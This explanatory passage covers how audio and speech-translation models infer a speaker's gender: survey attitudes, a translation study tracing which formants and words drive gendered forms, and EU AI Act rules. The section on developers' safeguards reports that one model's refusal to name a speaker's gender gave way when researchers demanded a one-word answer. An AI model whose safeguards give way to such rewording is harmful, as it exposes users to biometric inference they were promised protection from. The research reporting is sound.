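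This is a good argument against asking every time. It is a weaker argument against asking once and saving the answer, which works well for pronouns and titles, and it hardly applies to the many questions where gender is irrelevant. But saving the answer could increase stereotyping, since stating a speaker's gender in writing made the models in BASIS-Bench stereotype more.

Guessing silently may also put people off. In the same survey, 43.6% said they would avoid voice systems that inferred traits such as gender and ethnicity to tailor responses. Strong concern was more common among people who had never used a chatbot (43%) than among daily users (8%), and women were more worried than men. The share who would actually avoid a system that inferred only gender could well be lower, because the question also covered ethnicity and people don't always do what they tell a survey they will.

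### When grammar forces a choice

A translator sometimes has to specify the speaker's gender. In Italian, for example, "I have become a student" normally uses *diventata* for a woman and *diventato* for a man. Conti and colleagues (LREC, May 2026) traced how speech translation models choose between such forms in Spanish, French and Italian. They used models trained on a single public dataset, so they could count how often each form appeared in training.

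Their most accurate model produced the correct gendered form for 77% to 81% of words referring to female speakers and 91% to 94% of words referring to male speakers, depending on the language. Other models, which used a different encoder, were correct for 39% to 50% of the words for women and 73% to 77% of those for men.

The first suspected cause was the training data, where the masculine form made up about 70% of occurrences on average. But the best model wasn't simply copying the more common form of each word, since 173 of the 197 feminine words it produced in Spanish had appeared more often in the masculine.

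Conti and colleagues then replaced the encoder's output with zeros, so that the part of the model that writes the translation had no information from the recording. They measured its preference as

P(masculine form) / [P(masculine form) + P(feminine form)].

Without the audio, the model's preference for masculine forms averaged 0.74 to 0.81, stronger than the imbalance in the training data. With the audio, the model often went against this preference. For one woman's "become", its preference for the masculine *diventato* was 0.85 without her voice, but with her voice it gave the feminine *diventata* a probability of 0.99 relative to the masculine form.

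To find out which sounds mattered, the researchers repeatedly hid small random regions of the spectrogram and recorded how the balance between the two forms changed. As a check, they hid the 1% to 20% of the spectrogram that seemed most important. This reversed the model's choice of gender in 37% to 47% of cases, and they based the rest of the analysis on those cases.

The most influential frequencies were those of the first two formants, not pitch. This fits the finding that Qwen3-Omni could still often recognise gender after Al Ali and colleagues evened out the pitch. Pitch may still contribute, because nearly every successful reversal also hid part of the pitch range.

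The most influential word was most often "I", which ranked first in 36% to 46% of the reversed cases. Including related words such as "my" and "I'm" raises the range to 43% to 54%. "I" is gender-neutral, but it links the gendered term to the speaker, whose voice then supplies the gender. The less accurate models relied on such words much less. Feminine choices were also easier to reverse than masculine ones (52% to 67% against 19% to 25%), as expected if the models default to masculine and need evidence from the voice to choose feminine.

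The explanation is convincing for the cases that reversed, but those are fewer than half, and Conti and colleagues warn that it may not hold for audio models built on large language models. A translator that ignored the voice and always used the masculine would be wrong about every woman, while the best model here was wrong about roughly one gendered word in five. Conti and colleagues still don't recommend inferring gender from the voice, because it harms people whose voices don't fit the usual pattern.

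There are ways around the dilemma. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) describes a translator with an automatic mode and two others in which the user chooses masculine or feminine forms. People who don't want to be asked could use the automatic mode, and anyone whose gender it gets wrong can switch it off. A translator can also sometimes reword the sentence, as in French, where *j'ai vu le jour* ("I saw the light of day") can replace "I was born" and avoid both *né* and *née*, although it sounds more literary.

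### Developers' safeguards and EU law

Developers differ in how their models handle requests to name a speaker's gender. Of the eight audio models that Holtermann and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o Audio consistently declined, which they attribute to an explicit safeguard. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered and was right 99% of the time. When Liu and colleagues demanded a one-word answer, GPT-4o Audio gave a usable one for at least 161 of 180 recordings, so its safeguard depended on the prompt. Holtermann and colleagues point out that standard tests of audio understanding include gender recognition, so a model that declines will score lower. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

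The European Union's AI Act regulates biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data. Its preamble mentions sex as one such category. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Gender isn't on that list, so the ban doesn't cover guessing it from a voice.

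It is unclear whether gender is one of the "sensitive or protected attributes" that make categorisation high-risk under Annex III of the Act. EU equality law protects people from sex discrimination, but recital 54 of the Act refers to the characteristics in Article 9 of the EU's data protection law, which include neither sex nor gender. The duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect by December 2026, but Article 50 has applied since August 2026 and requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to inform the people exposed to it.

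Many voice assistants may fall outside these rules, because their purpose is to answer questions, not to sort people. The definition also exempts categorisation that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. A company that added a separate classifier to decide what to tell men and women would struggle to claim that exemption. It's harder to say how the Act applies to an audio model that nobody designed to classify speakers, but whose advice changes with the speaker's voice.
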